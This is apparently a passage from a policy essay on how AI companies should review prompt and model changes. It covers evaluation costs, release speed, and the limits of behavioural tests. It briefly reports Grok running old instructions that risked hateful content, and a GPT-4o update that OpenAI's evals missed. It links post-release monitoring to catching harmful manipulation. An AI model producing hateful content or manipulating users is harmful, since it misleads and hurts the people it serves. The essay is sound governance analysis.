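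None of these documents would have required a new assessment for Claude Code's length limits, which only made it slightly worse at programming. The EU code might have covered Grok's July 2025 instructions, had it applied then, because it directs companies to consider risks from hateful content. But xAI didn't know that the old instructions were going live, so it would have had no reason to start an assessment.

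### Where the sides really disagree

The four positions overlap a good deal. Nearly everyone wants a record of changes and some testing, and the remaining disputes are mostly about facts.

One open question is how much harm delay causes. People who want a fast path think a few hours matter, and for some attacks they are surely right. But AI and security companies rarely publish how much harm occurs between the discovery of a gap and its repair, so it is hard to judge how often speed is worth the risk. Companies do accept long delays when they think the stakes are high. In summer 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its security and monitoring.

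It is also unclear how much harm small prompt edits do. One instruction about length made Claude Code measurably worse, but OpenAI reviewed two months of changes to Codex's prompts and found that they hadn't made it worse. If most edits change nothing that users would notice, a full evaluation of each one is largely wasted. Detecting a 3-point drop takes about 864 tasks per version under favourable assumptions, or about 1,700 runs per edit. At $1 a run, a team that makes 200 edits a year would spend about $350,000, which is little to Anthropic but could be far too much for a start-up.

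The hardest dispute is over how far to trust behavioural tests. Someone who trusts them can let a product manager edit a prompt freely and rely on the tests to block bad changes, while someone who doesn't will want gradual release and quick reversal for every change, even one with perfect scores. OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o update that "Our evals won't catch everything", and its governance framework suggests that monitoring after release may deal with harmful manipulation better than evaluations beforehand. A company could measure how reliable its tests are by recording every fault users find after a release and checking whether the tests missed it. AI companies have published such findings for a few failures, but not for all the changes they release.
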